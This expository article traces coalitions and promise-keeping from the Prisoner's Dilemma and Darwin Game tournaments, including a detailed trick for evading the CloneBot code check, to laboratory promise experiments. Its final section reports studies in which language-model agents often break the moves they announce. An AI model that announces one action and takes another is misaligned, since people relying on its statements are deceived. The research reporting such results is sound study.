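Leaders and helpers used different sequences, which gave a stranger two chances to match one by accident but made deliberate copying harder. A helper cooperated with another helper only while the other did the same, so an impostor could exploit a helper only by using the leader's sequence. An outsider's program met the leader in just one match and had little chance to learn that sequence, though an author who already knew it could have written it into the program.

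With the BCH code, the leader averaged 2.57 points a move. An ordinary tit for tat program got 2.10, although the leader also played tit for tat against outsiders. A leader won 96% of the noisy tournaments with four helpers and 48% with one.

The helpers also did well, scoring about 2.29 points a move, more than any outsider. One accidental defection could start a long exchange of retaliation between two outsiders, whereas helpers that had recognised each other kept cooperating. The helpers' high scores also defeated a proposed remedy for team play, in which the organiser repeats the tournament and removes the lowest scorer each time. This removes the helpers when there is no noise, but in the noisy version it mostly removed outsiders. When the organiser ranked programs by their total score so far, teams of three or more won every time.

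When Kendall held a second contest in 2005, he limited each institution to 20 programs, and many more entrants submitted teams. Southampton's leader won the noisy league again, with 5% more points than its nearest rival.

### Godfathers, hitmen and clones

Slany and Kienreich named their leader Godfather and its helpers Hitmen. They worried that another program might "take over" a Hitman by stumbling on the right moves, so they repeated the handshake during the match. In each repeat, the Godfather cooperates once while the Hitman defects once. The Godfather picks its next two moves at random, and these determine whether the next handshake comes as soon as 8 moves later or as late as 26. Until then, the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates. If either program sees the other make an unexpected move, it treats the other as an outsider.

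The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points on each check. The random timing protects against a stranger that gets through once by luck, but an impostor written with knowledge of the whole scheme could set the timing itself and pass every check.

In 2004 Slany and Kienreich submitted a leader called Emperor with an army of 11,110 numbered clones. The organisers admitted one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimated that with 10,000 more, Emperor would have scored about 10.1 million points and Southampton's best program 2.1 million. They entered another team under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and put deliberate mistakes in his email to make him more convincing. The organisers did not notice. In 2005 their Godfather and 20 Hitmen won the noise-free league against a field of 192 programs.

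Organisers would struggle to ban such teams. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per entrant, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner. They then found that the same two had helped their own entry, which they said was not colluding with anyone. Apparently an ordinary pattern of moves by their entry had triggered the help by accident.

They also proved that no method can detect collusion in every case, even from the source code. One can write a program that runs some computation and colludes only if that computation finishes. A perfect detector could therefore determine whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

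Each of these teams had a single owner. Southampton's researchers lost nothing when a helper scored zero, because they won through the leader, and no helper had a separate author who might have preferred to win. The tournaments are good evidence that recognition is valuable to a loyal team, but they did not test whether programs with different owners would stay loyal. Slany remarked that he taught 750 computer science students a year, who could in theory all be enticed to take part. Each student would have needed a reason to submit a program designed to lose.

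### The Darwin Game

In about 2001, the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz took part in a contest where the coalition consisted of separate players, the last game of a college class. *The Darwin Pregame* (Mowshowitz, 2017) describes the preparations, and his story later inspired a public tournament, *The Darwin Game* (2020). He gives the numbers from memory.

About 30 students told the professor what their programs should do, and he wrote the code. The rules were as follows:

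1. Each player starts with 100 copies of its program in a common pool. The computer pairs the copies at random, so a program may meet itself.
2. On each turn, both programs name a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores the number it named. Otherwise neither scores.
3. A match lasts 102 turns, though the players don't know this in advance. A player's share of all the points then becomes its share of the pool in the next round.
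4. The player with the most copies after 200 rounds wins.

A program could see its opponent's moves in the current match but not its code or its author. Two programs could share the points equally by taking turns, with one playing 2 while the other played 3, for an average of 2.5 each. A more aggressive program could play 3 every time. Its opponent would fall behind by playing 2, but if it also played 3, both would get nothing.

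David, who was leading the class standings, recruited a large group through the class mailing list. Its members promised to submit programs that would open with 2-0-2, cooperate with any program that did the same, and always play 3 against all others. Mowshowitz, who was not a member and learned of the plan only after the first round, calls these programs CliqueBots. If there were enough of them, they would starve the other players out and share the victory.

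The opening earned two members 4 points each over three turns, instead of the 7.5 they could have had. It also needlessly let outsiders take up to 5 points on the second turn, when a member played 0. Opening with 2-5-2 would have earned members the same 4 points against each other and given outsiders nothing on that turn.

David and two others broke the promise. Their programs, which Mowshowitz calls MimicBots, sent the signal and cooperated with fellow members as promised, but they also cooperated with outsiders. The members' programs never saw the matches with outsiders, so they could not have exposed the MimicBots by checking an opponent's moves after the handshake, as the Southampton programs did.

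Mowshowitz's own program shows why this paid. It kept alternating 2 and 3 even against an opponent that played only 3s. Leaving out the opening moves, the average scores per turn were roughly these:

| Program | Against a coalition member | Against Mowshowitz's program | What Mowshowitz's program got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal CliqueBot | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| MimicBot | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A loyal member gave up 1 point a turn to deprive the outsider of 1.5. The whole coalition stood to gain as outsiders died off, but only the loyal members gave up points to bring that about, so the other three were free-riding.

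Punishing outsiders in this way works only if the coalition is large enough. In a pool of loyal members and programs like Mowshowitz's, the members would score above average only if they held more than 40% of the pool. The threshold also depends on how many outsiders give in. A reader of *The Darwin Pregame* simulated a pool in which 28% of the programs were CliqueBots. The coalition eventually won if 31% of the pool gave in to it and the rest fought back, but lost if only 30% gave in.

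As Mowshowitz remembers it, the three promise-breakers had grown from 100 copies each to about 130 after the first round, while he had about 109 and the loyal members had about 98. The loyal members were furious on the class message board, but their programs were already in the pool. The professor called them a "packed lunch" because the promise-breakers grew at their expense. The loyal members' numbers fell slowly at first and then quickly.

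Mowshowitz and the three players who had broken the promise soon held the whole pool. Mowshowitz expected to win because his program wasted no turns on a signal, but he was slowly losing ground when the game ended. David, one of the three, came fourth, so one of the other two must have won. Mowshowitz took the prize for the best overall performance in the class, which David had hoped to win.

He thinks that with roughly two more loyal members, the coalition would have grown from the first round and wiped out everyone who did not send the signal. That is plausible, because the loyal members were only about 2% short of maintaining their numbers in that round. If he is right, no one of the three could have rescued the coalition by keeping the promise, but all three together could have. He expects that the promise-breakers would have ended up with more copies than the loyal members even in a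 coalition large enough to succeed. Each player would therefore still have been tempted to leave the punishing to others, much as a firm gains by leaving a cartel that carries on without it.

This account comes from one participant, a rival of the coalition, who wrote it from memory some sixteen years later. He never saw the promise-breakers' exact programs, and nobody replayed the game with two more loyal members. He guesses that in a second game, classmates would not have trusted one another enough to form a coalition unless they could enforce its rules outside the game.

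## Did readable code stop betrayal in a tournament between people?

In October 2020, lsusr, a member of the online forum LessWrong, ran a public version of the Darwin Game in which programs could read their opponents' source code. Ten players promised to submit CloneBot, a program that would treat another program as an ally only if it contained the same code. Eight kept the promise and one submitted nothing. The tenth, Multicore, won the tournament with a program that passed the check but used a different strategy. The check did stop at least two other members of the group who had hoped to cheat.

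### The rules

*The Darwin Game* kept the scoring of the class contest that Mowshowitz had described. On each turn, both programs picked a whole number from 0 to 5, and each scored its own number if the two added up to 5 or less. Each entrant's share of the points set its share of the copies in the next round. Matches lasted 100 turns, so two programs could share up to 500 points, but entrants knew only that there would be at least 100 turns.

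The organiser changed four things:

- A program could read its opponent's source code.
- It knew the number of the current round.
- If it met a copy of itself, both copies automatically scored 2.5 points a turn.
- The tournament would continue until the population settled, instead of stopping after 200 rounds.

Copies of a program cooperated with each other automatically, so an early lead helped a program by making it meet itself more often. Mowshowitz, who entered the tournament, pointed out in the comments on *The Darwin Game* that once all the surviving programs cooperate, the one with the largest share will win.

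Players could coordinate, and lsusr encouraged them to. But nobody could submit several entries that worked together, as the Southampton team had done. A coalition therefore had to consist of people who each wanted to win.

A program could also run an opponent's code to predict its moves. But if that code crashed the program running it, lsusr would disqualify the program that crashed and restart the tournament without it.

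The final field had 54 programs. About 20 were simple ones that lsusr had added, such as a program that always played 0.

### The CloneBot proposal

A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed the coalition in a public comment before the deadline. Vanilla_cabs thought free-riders had defeated the class coalition because it had no way to make every member follow the agreed strategy, and that readable code would provide a way to do this.

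CloneBot worked like this:

1. It compared its opponent's code with its own, skipping each member's payload.
2. If the rest matched, the two programs took turns playing 2 and 3, and each finished the match with 250 points.
3. If it didn't match, CloneBot treated the opponent as an outsider. In the final version, it mostly cooperated with outsiders until round 10 and then became steadily more aggressive until round 60.
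4. From round 90, the shared code handed control to the payload, and each member played for itself.

Members of the class coalition had used three turns of every match to signal, but CloneBots recognised each other before the first turn. A pair of CloneBots also needed a way to determine which would play 3 first. Each program calculated this from the lengths of the two payloads and the round number, so the advantage switched sides every round.

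Vanilla_cabs included the payload because a coalition of identical programs would end in a boring tie. The members were to eliminate everyone else by round 90 and then compete against each other.

Joining carried little risk at first. Players told Vanilla_cabs in private that they would take part if enough others did. If there were at least six members, Vanilla_cabs would publish their names, and everyone on the list would have to submit CloneBot. Otherwise the plan would be off. Two players also pledged publicly to join, one if at least five people did and the other if at least eight did.

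Until the names were published, members had only Vanilla_cabs's word for how many members there were. Vanilla_cabs later explained that withholding the names kept people from worrying about low numbers and from making deals behind the organiser's back. Taleuntum, a member, feared that Vanilla_cabs would exploit this position. Publishing the list gave some protection against a false count, since anyone wrongly listed could have objected.

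A player called Measure objected to forming a coalition. Measure argued that once the clones had eliminated everyone else, they would face the same contest they had started with, so the players might as well let the best program win from the start. Measure thought everyone would be better off if no coalition formed, but that once one existed, each player would do better inside it. Measure also asked potential members how surprised they would be if someone got past the code check, or if someone who had pledged never submitted the program, both of which happened.

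### What members promised and what they planned

Vanilla_cabs eventually published ten names: arxhy, DaemonicSigil, Emiya, frontier64, Lanrian, Multicore, philh, simon, Taleuntum and Vanilla_cabs. At least three of them later said in the comments on *The Darwin Game* that they had considered cheating.

Taleuntum lied about wanting to join, in order to see the code and look for a mistake to exploit. The early versions had one. Bots were written in Python, a programming language where a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one. A member could therefore leave the shared code intact, redefine one of its functions after the payload, and still pass the check. After Vanilla_cabs fixed this, Taleuntum found no other mistake and submitted the agreed code.

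Philh had also been drawn to the same gap, and planned to call the treacherous program "bastardBot". When asked whether the code was airtight, philh carefully avoided a direct lie by replying, "I don't see anything I want to flag." Vanilla_cabs thought it 80% likely that philh was hiding a flaw.

Vanilla_cabs had known about the weakness and left it in to test which members could be trusted to help search for less obvious flaws. Of the three or so members who saw the code early, only Lanrian reported it. But Lanrian had also asked for a change that would make the clones easier for other programs to simulate, so Vanilla_cabs suspected a hidden motive and didn't hand over the search. Vanilla_cabs later accepted that the request was honest and that the test had identified a trustworthy member.

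After the gap had closed, philh tried to get Vanilla_cabs to open another. The two agreed to permit one harmless-looking extra line outside the main program. Then lsusr mistakenly told philh that this line would get a program disqualified. philh didn't warn the others, hoping somebody would use it. Another member, simon, included the line, but lsusr corrected the mistake and let simon's program play. In the end philh submitted the agreed code too.

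Members also lied about their payloads. Lanrian had warned the group against writing code that would crash programs trying to simulate it, because the victim might be a fellow member. Taleuntum falsely claimed to have submitted such a program, and later added that a friend had come up with the method, to suggest that someone outside the coalition might also be using it. Lanrian believed both stories and said the first may have been the reason for not submitting a simulator. The code check skipped the payloads, so claims like these remained cheap talk.

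### How Multicore got past the check

Multicore had not meant to join. He saw the clones as a serious threat and planned to copy their code once it became public. But a member asked for some secrecy, and Vanilla_cabs decided to show the code only to members. Multicore then offered to join. Vanilla_cabs believed the group was dangerously close to its minimum of six and felt there was no choice but to accept him.

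His promise got him the exact text that clones would recognise and the coalition's checking tool, which let him confirm before the deadline that his program would pass. He sent Vanilla_cabs helpful notes on other parts of the code but deliberately said nothing about security. Secrecy had kept the code from Measure, who never pretended to join, but it did not stop someone willing to lie from getting it.

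The final version of the check came out two days before the deadline. It required everything before the payload to match. Every line after that point had to begin with at least eight spaces, which in Python kept it inside the payload. Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way around these rules. He tried unusual line-break characters and mixtures of tabs and spaces, and read some of the source code of Python itself. The method he eventually found worked like this:

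1. Before comparing two programs, CloneBot tidied them with a standard Python function that cuts a text into lines.
2. This function also starts a new line at an obscure symbol called the group separator. When Python runs a program, it does not treat that symbol as the end of a line.
3. Python ignores everything from the start of a comment to the end of that line. Multicore found the first comment in the function that chose CloneBot's moves, and from there on he replaced the line breaks in the shared code with group separators.
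4. The check turned the separators back into line breaks and found the agreed text. Python saw one very long comment, skipped it and ran Multicore's own code from the first round instead of the ninetieth.

A member had suggested making everyone fit their payload on a single line, which would have left much less room for a trick like this. Vanilla_cabs had worried that some members would then submit programs that didn't work. After Multicore explained his method, members also discussed dropping the line-cutting function, but one doubted that a replacement would be any safer.

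### What MimicBot did

Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot (MimicBot for short), took turns with the clones as promised, and would have kept doing so until round 90. It betrayed the clones by continuing to cooperate with outsiders while the clones became more aggressive towards them. In the first rounds, MimicBot even gave way to opponents that kept playing 3, since 2 points a turn were better than none, but later it resisted them.

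Suppose that clones and outsiders both insist on playing 3 whenever they meet, so neither scores. The average scores per turn are then:

| Program | Against a clone | Against an outsider | Against MimicBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Outsider | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| MimicBot | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If clones make up 40% of the pool, outsiders 50% and MimicBot 10%, a clone averages 1.25 points, an outsider 1.5 and MimicBot 2.5. In the next round, the clones fall to 33%, the outsiders stay at 50% and MimicBot rises to 17%. The clones would outscore the outsiders only if there were more of them, but MimicBot gains on both groups, whichever is larger.

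Not all of the real programs were this inflexible, but a comment on *The Darwin Game* describes the same process. MimicBot helped the clones as much as they helped it, rather than taking points from them. Meanwhile, the clones and the outsiders lowered each other's scores.

Multicore also persuaded two people who had no time to write a proper entry to submit a program he called PasswordBot. It opened with two 3s, and if its opponent answered with two 2s, it played 2 for the rest of the match. MimicBot could then play 3 and finish with 298 points to PasswordBot's 202. MimicBot looked for openings like this by simulating its opponent's response to different sequences of moves. After the tournament, Multicore found that MimicBot had considered only the two PasswordBots safe enough to simulate, and he concluded that he hadn't needed simulation. Neither PasswordBot lasted beyond round 7.

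He had good reason to be cautious. One entrant had publicly shared a program called AbstractSpyTreeBot, which ran its opponents' code to predict their first move. Measure wrote a program, MeasureBot, that could detect when AbstractSpyTreeBot was running it. According to *The Darwin Game*, MeasureBot then replaced AbstractSpyTreeBot's move function with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot played 5 from the second turn on and took nearly all of the 500 points. The clones weren't exposed to this kind of attack because they compared an opponent's text and never ran its code.

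### The result

MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds of the official tournament, and MimicBot overtook it during the next 20. All eight clones died out between rounds 43 and 49, long before the end of their truce. MimicBot's last rival survived until round 1,208.

That rival belonged to a player called Insub and had no allies. It opened with 2. If the last two moves added up to 5, it copied its opponent's last move, which made the programs take turns. Otherwise, it chose at random between repeating the higher of the two moves and playing 5 minus that number. Mowshowitz came third with a program he had described in words for lsusr to code. Both programs outlasted every clone by more than 500 rounds, so joining the coalition was not the best way to survive in this field.

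### The pair inside the coalition

While writing up one of the runs, lsusr noticed a suspicious change in the population trend of a clone called A Very Social Bot. The clone's payload contained a comment quoting the film *The Matrix*, "Neo: I know Kung Fu" (*The Mutant Game*, 2020). Another clone, a_comatose_squirrel, had a matching line of dialogue in its payload.

These lines were passwords that the two programs would look for in each other's code after round 90. If they found them, they would keep cooperating with each other while fighting the remaining clones. In round 150, A Very Social Bot would play 5 on every turn against its partner, which would play 0 and give it all 500 points from each of their matches.

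This did not break the coalition's rules, because members could do as they liked after round 90. But the others expected everyone to fight alone. They could have read the passwords in the two programs' code if CloneBot had not deliberately ignored payloads. In a comment on *The Darwin Game*, lsusr thanked Vanilla_cabs for keeping the pair's existence secret on request. The secret pact never took effect, because both programs were eliminated before the truce ended.

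### The other runs

Before publishing the official result, lsusr ran the tournament twice with mistakes. In one run, lsusr accidentally left out AbstractSpyTreeBot. In the other, later named the Mutant Game, the software gave each program its own last move instead of its opponent's. It also gave the round number as 0 in every round, so the clones' truce never ended.

| Run | What happened to the clones | What happened to MimicBot |
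|---|---|---|
| Official tournament | All died by round 49 | Won |
| Without AbstractSpyTreeBot | All died by round 60 | Among four survivors at round 500 |
| Mutant Game | Outlived every true outsider by round 46, and one won | Led at round 30 and died in round 243 |

The run without AbstractSpyTreeBot went much like the official one. When the clones became more hostile after round 10, they lost ground. Multicore commented on *The Darwin Game* that without enough clones in the pool, their hostility would hurt them more than it hurt their opponents.

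The clones did far better in the Mutant Game. Most other programs relied on knowing their opponent's last move, so the false information probably ruined many of their attempts to cooperate. Clones recognised each other by their code and still shared all 500 points in each match, but according to *The Mutant Game*, they now split them 300 to 200 instead of equally. Because the round number never changed, the same clone got the larger share every time a given pair met.

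Those unequal splits determined which clones survived after the outsiders were gone. The winner was CliqueZviBot, submitted by Taleuntum, who had joined the coalition hoping to cheat it. The coalition had eliminated its opponents as planned, but most of those opponents were getting false information about the moves.

### Why the coalition failed

Under the code check, all eight clones that submitted the agreed code had to attack outsiders on the same schedule, so none could leave that work to the others, as members of the class coalition could. Multicore found a way to stay friendly with outsiders undetected, but it took more than eight hours, and the check stopped both Taleuntum and philh. Even philh, who had tried to cheat, put the chance that anyone would get past it at only 5%.

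Checking code could not have dealt with the member who submitted nothing. The failure to submit may not have been a betrayal, but it left the coalition smaller than its members expected. The eight loyal clones made up 15% of the starting pool, and ten would have made up about 18%. Nobody has published a rerun with all ten, so it's unclear whether the difference would have mattered.

The payload gave members a reason to join, but it also gave Multicore somewhere to put his own code. If the check had covered the entire file, he would have had no room for a different strategy. The freedom in the payload made no difference to the official result for the eight loyal clones, because they all died before round 90, but it could have hurt them later. Besides the secret pact, philh had written a payload designed to crash any program that tried to simulate it, despite the request not to.

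Multicore's code ran early because CloneBot and Python divided text into lines differently. A character-by-character comparison of the original text before the payload would have exposed the separators. But CloneBot tidied the text before comparing it because different computers mark line breaks in different ways, and a check that strict might also have rejected honest members.

Even with a perfect check, the clones might have lost. They were all bound to start attacking outsiders at round 10, which was poor timing, whether or not there were enough of them to win. Multicore later wondered who would have won without him, but neither he nor lsusr reported running that version. His betrayal explains why he did better than the other members more clearly than it explains why they died out.

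The result also depended on an unusual field. More than a third of the programs were simple ones written by the organiser, and many of the points in the early rounds came from exploiting them. The entrants were forum members who enjoyed plotting, and many knew how the earlier coalition had collapsed. Three of the coalition's ten members were would-be cheats. A coalition elsewhere might attract far fewer, or more if a large prize were at stake.

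## Do people keep promises that nothing enforces?

In laboratory experiments, people often keep promises that no code check or penalty backs, even when the other person cannot find out who broke one. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each pair played once, as follows:

1. B may write A a message in any words.
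2. A decides whether to trust B. If A declines, each gets $5.
3. B decides whether to roll a die, without knowing what A decided. If A declined, B's choice has no effect.
4. If A trusted B and B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing.

Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1. B profits from A's trust either way, so a promise to roll is not self-signalling, and a B who cared only about money would never roll. The researchers also ran versions without messages, with messages from A, and with $7 each if A declined:

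| Payoff if A declines | Who could write | Pairs | A trusted B | B rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 45 | 56% | 44% |
| $5 | B | 42 | 74% | 67% |
| $5 | A | 46 | 67% | 39% |
| $7 | Nobody | 48 | 23% | 25% |
| $7 | B | 49 | 47% | 49% |

Of the 48 Bs who promised to roll, 38 did (79%). Of the 43 who could have promised but didn't, 14 rolled (33%). Allowing messages from B raised the overall rate of rolling from 34% to 57% across the two payoff versions, which would not have happened if promises had no effect and honest people were simply readier to make them. Trusting a B who had promised also paid off, returning about $7.50 on average in the $5 version and $8.30 in the $7 version.

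### Guilt, or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. Let *τ* be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B rolling. B then thinks A expects 10*τ* dollars, and A gets nothing if B doesn't roll. If *γ* measures how sensitive B is to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10*γτ* to B, so B rolls when *γτ* is above 0.4. This requires a *γ* above 1 if *τ* is 40%, but only above 0.5 if *τ* is 80%. Guilt was a fixed loss *g* in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, but here a promise can increase the loss by raising *τ*.

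The researchers asked each B to guess what the As expected. In all five versions, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't. In the $5 version with messages from B, the averages were 73% and 45%. But this correlation doesn't show that expectations caused Bs to roll. People who mean to keep their word may assume that others can predict it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds with a new partner each time:

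1. Two students exchange short messages. Most promise to roll if they get the chance.
2. A computer picks one of them to make B's choice from the earlier game, with euros in place of dollars. The other, the recipient, makes no decision that affects the outcome.
3. In half the pairs, the computer replaces the recipient with one from another pair. The decider learns of the switch and can read the new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipient doesn't know whether a switch has occurred.

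Recipients who have heard a promise expect the same thing with or without a switch, so a decider who only dislikes disappointing people should treat them alike. But deciders have given their own word only to their original partners. The table shows how often they rolled:

| | Original partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
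| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had made a promise rolled more often only when paired with the person they had promised. They thought that new partners who had received a promise from someone else expected a roll almost as much, 0.76 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Guilt over disappointing a partner's expectations therefore cannot explain the gap, but a preference for keeping one's word can. Better coordination cannot explain it either, because the recipient made no move that the decider had to predict.

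Expectations may still affect how strongly a promise binds. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied what promisers thought their partners expected, and this changed how generously the promisers behaved. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) accept both experiments as causal evidence but point out that neither varied promises and expectations independently. The two results are compatible if people dislike breaking their word and dislike it more when someone is counting on it.

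The form of the promise matters too. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let B send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had without messages. If people kept promises only because they disliked lying, the ready-made promise should have worked about as well as a handwritten one. Lundquist et al. (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, also found the fewest lies when people chose their own words. A coalition that recruits members with a sign-up form may therefore get less loyalty than one that recruits them through conversation.

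CloneBot's members pledged themselves to an organiser before they knew who the other members were. Vanberg's result suggests that people who pledge this way may feel bound to the organiser but not to the members they would hurt by cheating.

### Knowing what the others will do

Even people who would break a promise for profit may cooperate when talk convinces them that others will. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way and two-way messages. In games like the stag hunt, where one option is safer, two-way talk always led to the better equilibrium, but one-way talk did not. Ellingsen and Östling's model predicts that one speaker is enough if both players reason two steps ahead, so real players seem to need reassurance from both sides. In another kind of game, which included a cooperative option, one-way talk made the best equilibrium more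 common, while two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures. An organiser who only makes announcements may therefore settle which plan to follow without convincing members that it is safe.

People also coordinate more often when they send a message before choosing a move than when they choose first and then write the message. This fits Farrell's side of his dispute with Aumann, whose sceptical argument is most persuasive when the speaker has already decided what to do.

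Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied larger groups, with 168 students at the University of Exeter acting as sellers. In every round, each seller named a price from 0 to 100 and the cheapest served the whole market, with ties splitting it. Most groups played 29 rounds without talk, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. The average selling prices were:

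| Sellers in the group | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

All 24 of these groups got higher prices once they could talk. Groups of four gained the most, because pairs already got fairly high prices without talking.

These sellers could punish a cheat in later rounds. Under the earlier formula for repeated games, *n* sellers can sustain a high price only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This is because a seller who slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit once instead of 1/*n* of it in every round. The discount factor here is the chance of another round, which was 5/6 after round 20 of each phase. That is just enough for six sellers and too little for eight.

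The groups of eight still sold at an average price of 55. They sold at 99 or 100, close to full collusion, in 36% of rounds, and at 0 or 1, close to full competition, in 18%. Their average price fell to about 39 in the last five rounds.

Six other groups of four talked first and then played in silence. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, against 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Groups that never talked stayed below 6 in both phases, so repetition alone did not raise the price. The sellers could make no new promises in the silent phase, so the earlier talk had probably left them with shared expectations that each round's prices then confirmed. Members who submit one program for a single round get no such confirmation.

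Who can hear the conversation also matters. In an experiment by Moellers, Normann and Snyder, one supplier sold to two competing firms. All three could earn more in total by restricting the quantity sold, but once one firm had agreed, the supplier was tempted to sell more to the other. When the supplier chatted privately with each firm, the quantity moved about halfway from its level without talk to the monopoly level. When all three chatted together, it reached the monopoly level. Open talk makes it harder for one member to offer two others incompatible deals, as C did to A and B.

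### From the laboratory to submitted code

The stakes in the promise experiments were small. Breaking a promise gained $4 or €4, and Vanberg paid for only one of his eight rounds. In 2005, Gneezy, in *Deception*, varied the stakes of a lie. One player knew which of two options would pay the other more and sent a message about it, true or false, before the other chose:

| Liar's gain | Victim's loss | Senders who lied |
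|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

People lied more when they had more to gain and less when the lie would do more harm. The amounts were small, but the results suggest that someone who would give up $4 to keep a promise might break it for a large prize. A contest won by the highest score could also make people less reluctant to tell harmful lies, because harming a rival helps the liar.

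Communication increases cooperation more when people talk face to face than when they write. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effects from earlier experiments and found an increase of 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, someone who has talked in person will cooperate more than someone who hasn't communicated about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who has exchanged written messages. The overall effect was stronger in larger groups, which is encouraging for coalitions.

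Much of the advantage of meeting in person seems to come from judging character. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 of those points (74%) to people recognising whether their partner was cooperative and acting accordingly. Anonymous authors can judge each other only by their text.

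But anonymity does not by itself stop people from keeping promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the trust game, meant to rule out concern for reputation as the motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, Van de Ven and Villeval (2015) instead revealed the sender's identity to an observer in Gneezy's game and found no change in lying.

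None of these experiments asked people to submit programs. The closest is the trust game, in which B had to choose before learning whether A had trusted them, much as an author submits a file before seeing the others. Most people who made promises kept them. A longer program gives its author more ways to betray people without breaking a promise, especially in a payload that the agreement doesn't cover. A reluctance to lie may restrain people's messages more than their code, as with philh's careful answer about CloneBot's security.

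Players may also regard deception as part of a tournament. CloneBot's members submitted the agreed code about as often as people kept their promises in the trust game, but at least two did so only because they had found no way to cheat.

Even if 79% of members kept their word without enforcement, the value of their promises would depend on how many defectors the coalition could tolerate. In a coalition of fifty, about ten members would break their promises. At that rate, the ten stag hunters described earlier would all keep their word only about 9% of the time.

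## Do language-model agents do what they announce?

Language-model agents often do not do what they announce. The same model may almost never deviate from its announcements in one game and almost always do so in another. Researchers usually have each agent announce a move in public, which is cheap talk, and then choose one in private. Some also have it write a private plan first, so that they can compare what it planned, announced and did. In most of these experiments the agents choose moves directly instead of submitting programs, so the results don't show how agents use submitted code.

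### Promises assigned to the models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. Groups of three, four or five players play each game once:

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Value of the dish (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (the dishes cost 2 and 8) |
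| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | 0 for staying; 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, but nothing for anyone if the total exceeds three per player |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 of five tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all tokens given |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times own effort |

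The researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models write them. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. This let them test every relevant combination of announcements. In Public Goods with three players, the model's own announcement can be any of six amounts and the other two players' announcements can total any whole number from 0 to 10, giving 66 situations. Each model faced about 756 situations across all games and group sizes. The researchers asked five times in each situation and took the most common answer.

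They counted a promise as broken whenever the move differed from the announcement, and sorted broken promises by their effect on the model and on the group, assuming that everyone else did as announced:

| Type | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
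| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

Breaking a promise can be a win-win in the Weakest Link game. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and another player has announced 2. If the model keeps to 5, its payoff is 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. If it drops to 2, its payoff is 2 and the others lose nothing. But in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable broken promise is selfish.

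On average the models broke 56.6% of their promises. The first column of figures below covers all games and group sizes, and the others cover groups of three:

| Model | All games | Diner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 67% | 41% | 53% |
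| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 33% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 67% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% | 50% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| *An agent that ignores its own announcement* | 66.7% | 50% | 83% | 83% |

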